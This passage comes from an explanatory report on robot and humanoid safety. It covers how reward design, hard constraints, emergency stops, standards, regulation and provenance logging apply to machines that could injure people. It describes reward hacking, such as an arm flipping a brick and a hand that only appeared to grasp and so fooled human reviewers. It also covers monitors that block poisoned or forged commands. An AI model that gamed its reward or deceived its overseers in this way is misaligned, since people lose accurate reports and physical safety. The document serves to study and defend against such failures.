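Such accidents are common among people who inspect and repair robots. 세계일보 reports 26 deaths involving industrial robots in South Korea from 2014 to 2024. About 60% of accidents happened during irregular work such as repairs, inspections and preparation, and in about 83% of those, nobody had stopped the robot first. So about half of all the accidents happened during irregular work on a running robot. Im Sung-soo, a mechanical engineer at Kyung Hee University, attributes about 60% of robot accidents to missing or malfunctioning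 guards. The two causes can overlap, since a working gate switch would stop a robot that a technician had forgotten to turn off.

On 21 September 2026, a robot at a food factory in Goseong county crushed another man in his forties, who died four days later. Police suspect that he and a colleague had gone under the robot to check why it had stopped. The colleague came out first, assumed that the other man had followed and restarted it, according to the Seoul Shinmun (서울신문) report *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026). The company said, in another report in the same newspaper, that staff had moved the workers out of the area and didn't notice that the man was still inside, arranging products on a pallet. Police were still investigating in late September. In both accounts, somebody restarted the robot without knowing whether everyone was out, and a better box sensor would not have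 prevented that.

Factories have a simple remedy, which is for everyone who goes in to hang a personal padlock on the power switch and remove it only after coming out. The two men under the robot would have hung two padlocks, and the colleague could have removed only his own. Padlocks don't work for tests that need the power on, and people can also get around physical barriers. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, jumped over a barrier that would have cut the power if he had opened it, and the robot killed him.

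A humanoid in a shop or a home has no locked fence around it, so its designers have to program it to avoid people.

### Perception, objective and constraint

The packing robot's program isn't public, but a very simple rule could explain either police account:

grip if box(s)

Here s is the sensor reading, and box(s) is true if the software finds a box in it.

When the robot's perception is wrong, box(s) is true although there is no box. Police gave this explanation on 8 November. The remedy is a sensor that recognises boxes better.

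With a missing constraint, the software correctly finds a box, but no rule forbids gripping it while a person is in the way. This fits the explanation of 9 November. A sensor that never mistook a man for a box would not have saved him, because he was holding a real one. The rule should have been

grip if box(s) ∧ ¬person(s)

so that a person within reach blocks the grip, whatever else the sensor detects. The kick in Urumqi would be a similar failure if it came from a stored routine with no check for people nearby.

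A system with the wrong objective may recognise both the box and the person and still choose a harmful movement because that movement scores best. Suppose the plant replaces the simple rule with a learning system that earns one point for every box it stacks. A worker is standing between the conveyor and the pallet. Moving around him takes two seconds longer, which reduces the number of boxes stacked per hour, so the system learns to swing the arm straight through the place where he is standing, unless the impact would make it drop the box.

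*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the same argument using a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. An objective that mentions only one part of the world implicitly gives the rest no weight. Nothing in an instruction to move boxes distinguishes a person from a vase, so another part of the system has to protect people, such as a penalty for contact, a rule that stops the arm or a fence.

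The person check in the corrected rule can fail too, for example if a stack of boxes hides the worker. Many factories therefore use a light curtain, which stops the machine when anything interrupts its row of light beams, so it doesn't need to recognise a person. But boxes have to get in, so engineers often set some of the beams to switch off briefly when a box arrives. A person who enters right behind the box may go undetected.

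### How a penalty that worked yesterday fails today

Subtracting points when a learning system touches someone teaches it to avoid people only if the penalty is large enough, and the size needed can change from one day to the next.

Suppose a robot carrying parcels through a building loses 0.5 points for every second a delivery takes. It can wait for people to clear a corridor or squeeze past them, with a 20% chance of contact. If squeezing past saves T seconds and each contact costs P points, the expected gain from squeezing past is

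0.5T − 0.2P

and the robot does so whenever this is positive, which means whenever P is less than 2.5T. If squeezing past saves 8 seconds, the robot gains 4 points, so it goes ahead unless contact costs more than 20 points. The designer chooses a penalty of 50, which seems generous.

The next day the building is crowded, and waiting would take 30 seconds longer than squeezing past.

| Time saved | Points saved | Expected cost of contact at P = 50 | What the robot does | Penalty needed to make it wait |
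|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 4 | 10 | Waits | More than 20 |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 10 | Either, as both score the same | More than 50 |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 10 | Squeezes past | More than 75 |

A robot that has waited for weeks now pushes into a group of people because doing so saves more than 20 seconds. Its program, penalty and goal are unchanged, although to the people in the corridor it looks as if the robot's character has suddenly changed or an intruder has taken over.

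The example assumes that crowding makes the wait longer but leaves the chance of contact at 20%. If the crowd also raised that chance to 40%, the expected penalty would be 20 points and the robot would still wait, but only if its estimate of the chance rose too. If it learned that estimate in a quiet corridor, it will underestimate the risk just when the time saving is greatest. A real network learns whichever behaviour scored well in training rather than calculating this formula, so the change may be less abrupt or happen at a different delay.

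Raising the penalty only increases the delay needed before the robot will risk contact. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot would refuse a 20% chance of contact to save 30 seconds, but would accept it to save seven minutes. Capping the points lost through delay works better. If a late delivery can never lose more than 8 points, a penalty of 50 rules out the 20% risk however long the delay is. But the robot would still accept any risk below 16% (8 ÷ 50) if the delay were long enough.

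### Rewards that robots have exploited

Researchers have documented many cases of reward hacking in robot learning. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. One of their rewards depended on the height of the red brick's underside, which stacking would raise off the table. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down instead, which also raised its underside.

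That failure was harmless and easy to notice, like that of the spinning household robot in the 2025 survey by Surve and colleagues. Humanoids add the danger of violent movement. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained a G1 to get up from different positions. A reward for being upright doesn't discourage the robot from throwing its arms about as it gets up, so the researchers also rewarded smooth movement and limited how fast the robot could move, to reduce shaking and violent motions on the physical robot. Without these additions, a robot could score well by leaping up while somebody was leaning over to help it.

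In 2026, Bao and colleagues tested safety filters that can relax a limit for a set penalty. These filters have a related weakness, because their designer has also allowed safety to be traded against other goals.

None of these experiments injured anyone. They show that rewards often leave out something their designers cared about, but they don't show how often this makes a working humanoid hit a person.

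### Limits that no time saving can outweigh

A hard constraint removes the trade-off. Instead of subtracting points for contact, the designer makes the robot choose the fastest route among those that satisfy

p ≤ ε

where p is the chance of contact and ε is the highest chance the designer permits. With ε = 0.1%, the robot may not squeeze past at a 20% risk, whether that would save eight seconds or eight hours.

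The limit still has to suit the amount of work. A robot that makes 200 trips a day, each with the full 0.1% risk, has a chance of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of touching somebody on any given day. That may be acceptable for a brush against a sleeve but not for a blow to the head. A designer can add a limit that depends on distance, such as a maximum speed of 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person. This limits the harm when the estimate of p is wrong, and a test engineer can measure speed and distance more easily than a probability.

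The word "constraint" can also mislead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Achiam and colleagues, presents a widely used way to train a system under safety limits, but it limits only the average penalty for unsafe behaviour over many runs. A robot could stay within that limit and still knock someone down on one trip in a thousand. A manufacturer that advertises constrained training should therefore explain whether the limit applies to every movement or only on average.

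The main objection to strict constraints is that they can leave a robot unable to act. Suppose each person near the route adds 0.04 percentage points to the chance of contact. The robot may go when two people are nearby, because the risk is 0.08%, but it has to wait when there are three, because the risk is 0.12%. If the lobby always has three people, the robot never makes a delivery.

In a dense crowd, a robot's planner can conclude that every path is unsafe and stop altogether. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). They argue that predicting each person's path more accurately would not solve it, because the planner ignores how people make room for one another. A robot that accounts for this cooperation can find a path through the crowd, but it then depends on people stepping aside, which a person looking at a phone or a patient on crutches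 may not do.

Standing still can be dangerous as well, for example if the robot is blocking an emergency exit. Designers therefore need to specify what the robot should do when no route satisfies the limit. It could ask people to let it through, then back away the way it came, then call an operator. Each step takes time, but none requires the robot to accept a higher risk of contact.

If a robot keeps freezing, its owners may also loosen its safety limits. A car-parts manufacturer told the newspaper Segye Ilbo that accidents happen when workers alter safety devices to keep production running. A limit that stops the robot 50 times a shift may therefore protect people less than a slightly looser one that staff leave alone.

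### Hazard analysis with STPA

To write a constraint, engineers first have to think of the danger. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). First, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Second, they draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. Third, they look for ways each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what could lead a controller to give an unsafe command.

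Giving a command can be unsafe, and so can not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or letting it last too long or end too soon. The table applies these four cases to the permission for a packing robot's arm to move.

| How the permission could be unsafe | Example | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gives it | The arm starts while a cleaner is working on it | Sensors that block movement while a person is inside |
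| Nobody gives it | The arm has pinned someone and can't move off them | A way to move the arm by hand |
| It comes too early | A colleague restarts the robot before the last worker is out | A personal padlock for each worker |
| It lasts too long | The arm stays active after a test, and a technician steps in | Permission that expires unless someone renews it |

A robot that stops moving is still dangerous to someone trapped under its arm. This case, in the second row, is easy to overlook because engineers tend to think of "no movement" as the safe state.

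The analysts could ask the same questions about an objective. For the delivery robot, they would ask when "go through the corridor" is unsafe, and one answer is when people are standing in it. They would then ask what could make the robot go anyway. A sensor might miss the people, a stranger might send the command, or the robot might get more reward for going than for waiting. The last answer would lead them to the time penalty, which they would miss if they looked only for broken parts, because every part is working.

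STPA doesn't calculate how likely a scenario is, so it can't show whether a robot is safe enough. Its results also depend on who takes part, because a team without a maintenance technician might never think of somebody carrying a box up to the sensor.

### Testing and reviewing a reward

Simulation can find thresholds that ordinary testing misses. Suppose delays of more than 20 seconds occur on one trip in 500. A tester who simulates 500 typical trips has a 37% chance of seeing none. If she instead raises the delay herself from 0 to 60 seconds in one-second steps, she needs only 61 settings, and the robot's behaviour changes at about 20 seconds. She can also vary the number of people, their walking speed and the accuracy of the sensors in this way.

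If the simulated people always step aside, a robot trained with them will learn that pushing forward is safe, and no test in the same simulator will reveal the mistake. The simulation needs some people who stop, turn back, fall over or don't notice the robot.

People should also review the reward, but watching the robot isn't enough. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that people trained by judging short videos of it. It was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reviewers rewarded this because it looked like success from the one angle they saw. A second camera would have shown that the robot wasn't holding the object, and a record of contact forces would help reviewers notice a shove that looks gentle on video.

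Reviewers can also convert the points into a quantity that is easier to judge, such as time. In the delivery example, a penalty of 50 points with a loss of 0.5 points per second means the robot treats hitting a person as no worse than arriving 100 seconds late. Most people would refuse to approve that exchange, though few would notice the problem from seeing the number 50 in a configuration file.

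## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

When a sensor misses a person, or a badly chosen reward makes a robot push past people, someone has to be able to stop the robot. An industrial arm is easy to stop because brakes hold its joints when the power is cut, and its base can't tip over. But a humanoid falls over without power, and may land on the person who pressed the stop button.

Machinery standards generally assume that a machine without power is safe, but a two-legged robot is safe only while its balance controller works. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap.

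### ISO 25785-1 and the gap between existing standards

An international committee is writing a safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed it as a committee draft under review in June 2026, and as a working draft a year earlier. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that the target for publishing the standard is May 2028, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Franklin called 36 months fast for a standard. Manufacturers cannot have a humanoid certified against it until it is finished.

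Franklin said the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee therefore defined the group by balance, and the draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels.

The proposal for the standard, published by the British standards body BSI, explains why existing standards don't cover these machines. The table also covers what the new draft leaves out.

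| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from a robot that moves around, and places open to the public |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, for example in homes | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that balance actively | Homes, public places, and robots that an operator alone steers |

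ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but it too excludes those that balance actively.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes cybersecurity. When the certification company SGS (2026) assessed a robot arm from the Chinese manufacturer DOBOT against the standard, it checked access control, authentication, secure communication and secure software updates. A G1 with the flaws that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 would probably have failed several of these checks. But according to ISO (2025), the part of the standard that covers the robot itself doesn't apply where the public has access.

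The new standard wouldn't have covered the robots that kicked two children in Xiangyang and Urumqi either, because both robots were performing in public venues. ISO 13482 comes closest to covering such robots, but its first edition dates from 2014, long before anyone could rent a humanoid for a show.

Standards are voluntary, though Franklin points out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version of ISO 25785-1. In China, a draft guideline from the industry ministry calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, covering subjects including safety governance and a unique identifier for each robot (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)).

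Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards. An emergency stop needs all three because it has to keep the robot upright, resist cyberattacks and comply with safety standards.

### The three stop categories

EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

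| Category | Standing robot | Walking robot | Robot carrying a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Folds up or topples | Falls, usually in the direction it was walking | Falls and drops the load |
| 1 | Falls when the power goes off, unless it has sat down first | Stops on its feet, then needs to sit or kneel | Needs to put the load down first |
| 2 | Keeps standing | Takes a step or two, then stands | Stands holding the load until the battery runs low |

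A Category 2 stop looks best for a humanoid, but it leaves the motors powered, so a technician who walks up to the robot has to trust that the software won't make it move again. The robot may also fall later, when the battery runs out.

Machinery standards also allow only Category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, so a robot that keeps using power to stand doesn't meet the requirement. Ding and colleagues encountered this problem with a Unitree G1 EDU, which stays standing when stopped. They write that its stop "tentatively" resembles Category 1, but they describe power staying on to hold the robot upright, which fits Category 2 better. They leave the final classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally and whether it ever removes power.

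A humanoid could satisfy Category 1 by kneeling or sitting down before the power goes off. This takes time and free floor space, and a robot in a narrow aisle or on a staircase may have neither. A designer could hang the robot from an overhead rail instead, but then it could work only under the rail.

### Why the stop needs its own hardware

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system around their G1 to find out how much of it they could certify. The robot carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A light curtain monitors the open side. If somebody interrupts the beams or presses the emergency button, a safety computer outside the robot sends a stop command by radio. The robot also halts if the radio link fails, and it stays still until an operator resets the system.

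The system outside the robot uses established technology. In a Siemens reference example with similar equipment, the part that detects the danger has a dangerous failure rate of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and the part that decides to stop has a rate of 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which together is about one dangerous failure in 170 million hours. Two electrical switches then cut the power, and engineers can calculate a failure rate for those too. Ding and colleagues couldn't use such switches because the G1 would fall, and they have no failure rate for the balance controller they used instead. Siemens sells the equipment outside the robot, so it has an interest in showing that the equipment works, but Ding and colleagues don't claim that the whole system is certifiable.

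A program on the G1's own Linux computer receives the stop command and passes a halt request to the balance controller. This computer isn't built to safety standards, so a crash could prevent the stop. An intruder with root privileges, which Laflamme gained on the same model, could presumably block it too. The radio protocol relies on sequence numbers, a timer and a checksum, so it wouldn't keep out a forged command. The cell also has no switch to cut the power as a last resort.

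The stop has to work even when the main computer is compromised, so it can't depend on that computer. It needs its own sensor, because an intruder could otherwise feed it an image of an empty room. It needs its own processor, with software that the main computer can't change. It also needs its own connection to the motor drives, and the drives must ignore the main computer's joint commands after a stop.

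The separate processor on an industrial arm only has to cut the power, but on a humanoid it has to keep the robot upright. It therefore also needs tilt and joint-angle measurements and its own balance controller, which adds much more software to verify. If this second controller also fails, the drives can still connect each motor's windings together, which makes the joints resist movement without any power. The robot then sinks more slowly, though it can still topple.

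### How a simple controller takes over from a complex one

Engineers can't verify every movement a large neural network might produce, but they can restrict the network to situations from which a simpler controller could still stop the robot. This arrangement is called a Simplex architecture.

Let E be the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the robot to a safe stop. On every cycle the complex controller proposes a command u, and a monitor predicts the next state from the current one:

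x_next = f(x, u)

If x_next is in E, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately. It can still stop the robot, because the current state x passed the same check one cycle earlier.

Suppose the simple controller can stop a robot that is walking at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot is moving at 1.4, and a poisoned VLA commands it to speed up to 1.6. The monitor predicts that the next state will be outside E, blocks the command and lets the simple controller stop the robot. The monitor doesn't have to detect the poisoning, so it would also block the command if it were forged or resulted from a reward that favours running.

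The guarantee holds only if the prediction is correct. If someone pushes the robot from behind and it reaches 1.6 metres per second despite the prediction, the simple controller may be unable to stop it. The monitor must also account for people, because the robot's hand can hit somebody before the robot stops, even if it stays on its feet.

The hardest part for a humanoid is finding E. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls E the safe-stoppable envelope and trains a neural network to recognise it for a fixed emergency controller. In effect, the network predicts whether the robot would stop safely if somebody pressed the stop button now. Ding and colleagues object that this kind of approach gives a probability rather than a guarantee that an inspector could certify.

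*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) measures that probability. Its software learns a way to stop the G1, estimates whether a stop is still possible and chooses between stopping and a controlled fall. Developers would train it once for each type of robot, whereas earlier fall predictors depended on the behaviour the robot was performing. In simulation, 96.4% of stops from 179,650 starting states that differed from the training data succeeded, and about 6,500 failed. The false-positive rate was 3.89%, which presumably means that the software predicted a stop was possible in about one in 26 of the states from which the robot would fall.

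A controlled fall can be the better choice when the robot is running, turning sharply or has both feet off the ground. Forcing it to stay upright may only delay the fall and make it less predictable. A robot that starts a controlled fall early can bend its knees and turn away from people, if it has detected where they are.

The simulated success rate is still far from what industrial safety requires. The highest performance level for machinery allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If somebody stopped a robot once per eight-hour shift and 3.6% of the stops failed, it would fall about once every 222 hours. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because many starting states may have been harder than ordinary walking and most falls wouldn't hit anyone. But those two factors are unlikely to make up for a roughly 45,000-fold difference.

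### How much distance a stop needs

A stop has to begin early enough to finish before the robot reaches anyone. Suppose a person and a robot are walking towards each other. The required gap is

S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b

where v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the time the system needs to react, t_s the time the robot then needs to stop, and b its braking distance. The person keeps walking the whole time, while the robot continues at full speed only until it reacts.

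ISO 13855, which covers where to place light curtains and similar devices, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, stops in 0.5 seconds and needs 0.25 metres to brake, the gap is

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.31 metres

The person walks nearly three quarters of the basic 1.31 metres. The designer must also add allowances for measurement error. If the sensor's position reading can be off by 10 centimetres for the person and 5 centimetres for the robot, the gap grows to 1.46 metres. The table shows how the basic distance changes when one assumption changes.

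| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 1.31 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard | 0.67 m |
| Robot has to finish a 0.4-second step before braking | 2.35 m |
| System takes 1 second to react | 3.65 m |
| Robot falls towards the person after stopping | 2.61 m |

A wheeled robot can brake at any time, but a walking robot has only one foot on the ground for much of each step and may have to put the other down before it can stop. The one-second reaction time is roughly what the intrusion-prevention system in the survey by Surve and colleagues needed. A robot in a normal-sized room can't stay 3.65 metres away from everyone.

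The last row assumes that the robot is 1.3 metres tall, about the height of a G1, and falls without bending, so its head lands 1.3 metres from its feet. At the minimum gap of 1.31 metres, the person may be right in front of the robot when it halts, so the designer has to add the full 1.3 metres of the fall to that gap. The fall would reach further if the robot's arms were raised, and less far if its knees folded. A robot of this height can fall across most of a cell 1.5 metres wide, like the one at Siemens.

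The fall would also be fast. For a uniform rod of height h that tips over from upright, the top hits the ground at

v = √(3gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 1.3 metres, that is about 6.2 metres per second, or 22 kilometres per hour. From a lean of five degrees the rod takes about 1.1 seconds to land, which gives an alert adult some chance to step aside. A small child or a person in a wheelchair may not manage it.

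### Limits on speed, force and torque

A designer can also make a collision less harmful by limiting the robot's speed and force. These limits, like the stop, belong on hardware that the main computer can't change.

For a limb that presses steadily against someone, the force depends on the joint's torque τ and the distance r from the joint to the point of contact:

F = τ / r

A joint that produces 100 newton metres of torque pushes with 200 newtons at half a metre from its axis, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, limits steady force on the face to 65 newtons. To stay within that limit at the same distance, the joint could produce at most 32.5 newton metres.

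The same limit would make the robot much less useful. Holding a 20-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of the shoulders takes about 39 newton metres per shoulder, not counting the weight of the arms. The legs need even more torque. If a 32-kilogram robot stands on one bent leg and its weight acts 15 centimetres behind the knee, the knee has to produce about 47 newton metres to hold it up. A kick uses the same motors as standing, so the designer can't protect a child by making the legs weak. A limit on leg speed works better, but it has to allow the quick recovery step that prevents a fall.

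A torque limit doesn't cap the force of a blow, because a moving arm carries energy even after its motor switches off. That energy is

E = ½mv²

so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. An arm that hits like a two-kilogram weight delivers 16 joules at four metres per second and only one joule at one metre per second. A 32-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 65 centimetres releases about 200 joules. Gravity supplies that energy, so no limit on the motors will reduce it.

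The simplest compromise is to let the robot work fast when nobody is near and slow down as people approach. In a warehouse aisle that is usually empty, this adds little time. In a home or a crowded shop, somebody is nearly always within two metres, so the robot would move slowly for most of the day. A ten-metre trip that takes 10 seconds at one metre per second takes 33 seconds at 0.3 metres per second. Manufacturers who advertise a capable household robot therefore have a reason to raise the speed limit near people.

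### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI, has accused it of giving in to such pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it dismissed him for warning executives about its humanoids.

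Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, which says Gruendel tested how hard a robot could hit in July 2025. He alleges that the force was twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in the steel door. He says the company began work on an emergency stop to protect employees but largely abandoned it, and removed a safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

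Figure denies this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. Gruendel says he received a $10,000-a-year raise the day after the impact test. According to the complaint, as summarised by the law firm DDG in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Figure gave a "change in direction" as the reason when it dismissed him on 2 September. If the court accepts that account, Figure will have to explain why it gave two different reasons.

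These accounts date from the first weeks of the case, and no ruling or settlement seems to have become public since. The published excerpts give the impact force as multiples of other forces but omit the measured value and the contact area, so outside engineers can't check it. The suit mostly concerns the Figure 02, which the company has since replaced with a newer model.

A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robot was. California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can rebut this. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot could break a skull, and Figure could win by showing that it had other reasons to dismiss him, even if his measurements were right.

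## Detecting a bad command and recording where it came from

An emergency stop can limit an injury, but an investigator needs a provenance log to find out why the robot moved. This is a tamper-evident record of each command's source, the permission it used and the movement that followed. None of the public accounts of robots kicking or lunging at people in 2025 and 2026 includes such a log. From January 2027, European law will require manufacturers to keep part of this record.

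### Records that European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard, and the controls must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Researchers have already published two Bluetooth attacks on Unitree robots, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that another was unforeseeable.

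The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. The information must remain available for a period that depends on its type.

| Information | How long it must be available |
|---|---|
| Which software the machine needs to operate safely | At all times |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Five years after the upload |
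| Decisions by software-based safety systems, in machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | One year after collection |

After a kick like the one in Xiangyang, these records could show whether somebody had changed the robot's software, but not necessarily which command the operator sent. The five-year and one-year records are kept "exclusively" to prove compliance when a national authority asks, so these clauses give an injured child's family no right to see the data.

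The one-year rule may not cover the VLA that chose the movement. A manufacturer could argue that a VLA doesn't evolve if its weights stay fixed after the sale. The rule is also limited to software with a safety function, such as a program that detects people, and the VLA may not qualify.

The regulation exempts machines designed for the police, for temporary research in laboratories and for moving performers in a show. It also exempts household appliances that come under separate EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, but it's unclear whether a humanoid that does the laundry counts as one. The exemption for amusement parks covers only equipment specific to them, so an ordinary G1 rented for a martial arts show would probably have to comply.

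In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers urge the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027, when most of another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, takes effect. The signatories estimate that complying will cost more than a million euros per platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. European trade unions reply, in CEN-CENELEC's *Don’t Stop Me Now*, that extra time must not make workers less safe.

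The manufacturers' point about missing standards is reasonable. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) still lists as a draft the standard on protection against corruption, which covers logging and collecting evidence. But manufacturers can stop building the same key into every robot without a new standard.

The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but did not grant the delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the main technical duties for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text quoted in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), written after the amendment, still gives 20 January 2027 as the regulation's own start date.

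Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report a serious security incident within 24 hours of learning of it and to send details within 72 hours. Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Lider's *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje*). The duty extends to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but a researcher's private warning doesn't trigger it. Even if the Act had applied in May 2025, Unitree wouldn't have had to report UniPwn when the researchers first wrote to it, unless it knew of an actual attack.

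### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

The United States has restricted imports instead. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced mobile robots, including humanoids, to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. New models on this list generally can't get the authorisation required for import or sale (FCC, 2026). The Department of War can approve exceptions.

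The restriction depends on where a robot is made, not on the company's nationality, as Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) points out. To count as domestic, a robot must come from a US factory and more than 65% of its component costs must be for US components, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026). If a Californian company assembles a humanoid in Texas from $20,000 of parts, and only $12,000 (60%) of that is for American parts, the robot is foreign-produced. Fixed industrial arms are exempt, but robot vacuums and lawnmowers are not.

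The government's reasons include hijacking, and its security determination warns that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says the determination also cites a case in which somebody remotely accessed as many as 7,000 robots in American homes. This is probably the DJI Romo case, although earlier reports placed those vacuums around the world and described the access as accidental.

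The restriction does little to fix the flaws. Shops can still sell, and owners can still use, any model that the FCC has already authorised, even if strangers can take it over by Bluetooth. The restriction would not affect a new American robot with one key for the whole fleet, but a new Chinese robot that authenticated every command would need an exception.

The country of production may matter for a different danger. A foreign government could force a manufacturer to send its robots a harmful update with a valid signature. But the FCC's rule doesn't require any robot, foreign or American, to keep a record that would reveal such an update.

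### What a useful log contains

A useful log links the request to the movement. Suppose a humanoid in a bakery carries trays of bread to a van. One morning it walks into a baker and bruises her shoulder with the edge of a tray. On other mornings it had always waited for people to move, so the owner suspects a hacker. The robot's log for that trip contains these entries:

| Entry | What the robot recorded |
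|---|---|
| Sender | Shift manager's tablet, command 2207 with a valid tag, 5:41:50 |
| Permission used | "Carry", which version 18 of the authorisation list grants to shift managers |
| Model and software | Planner 3.1, VLA 7.4, controller 2.0, all with the manufacturer's hashes |
| Original instruction | "Get the trays to the van before six" |
| Plan | Lift tray, walk through the oven aisle, put tray in van |
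| Rejected option | Wait for the aisle to clear: 29 points, against 41 for walking through |
| Sensor state | Person in the aisle, 1.8 metres ahead |
| Motor command | Walk at 0.8 metres per second; measured speed 0.8 |
| Override | None |

The investigator first compares this with the tablet's log, which shows the tablet sent command 2207 one second earlier. She then checks the staff roster and finds that the manager was on duty and should have had permission to give this command. The measured speed matches the commanded speed, so the robot walked as its software directed, and it had also detected the baker.

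The robot collided because it lost points for being late, and with six o'clock approaching, waiting would have lost it more points than risking contact with somebody. The fault was a misspecified objective, not a hack, and no earlier trip had run late enough to reveal it.

If a stranger had copied the tablet's key and sent the command, the robot's log could look the same, but the tablet's log would have no command 2207. If a trainee had sent the command with permissions that an administrator had given him by mistake, both logs would contain it, and the error would show only in the roster. The investigator should make all three checks even after one finds a problem, because a forged command can also trigger a badly chosen objective.

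The rejected option is easy to leave out because the robot never acted on it. Without the two scores, the investigator would know that the robot saw the baker and kept walking, but not why.

A poisoned model leaves less obvious traces, because the robot may swing its arm at somebody even when the plan is harmless and the software hashes are correct. An engineer can then feed the saved camera images to the same VLA and to an older, trusted version, and compare the movements. A VLA may choose at random among several likely movements, so the engineer may not be able to reproduce the swing unless the log also includes the starting value of the random number generator.

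A robot can't store everything at full speed for long. If it records 860 bytes of joint commands 500 times a second, an eight-hour shift produces 12.4 gigabytes, without counting images. The robot could overwrite this detailed record every ten minutes and preserve it only after a collision, an alarm or a stop. It can keep the short entries in the table much longer because they take up little space.

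### Tampering and privacy

To reveal whether an intruder has edited the log, the robot can calculate a running hash after every entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(eₙ))

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous running hash. If somebody later changes entry 500, its hash and every running hash after it change.

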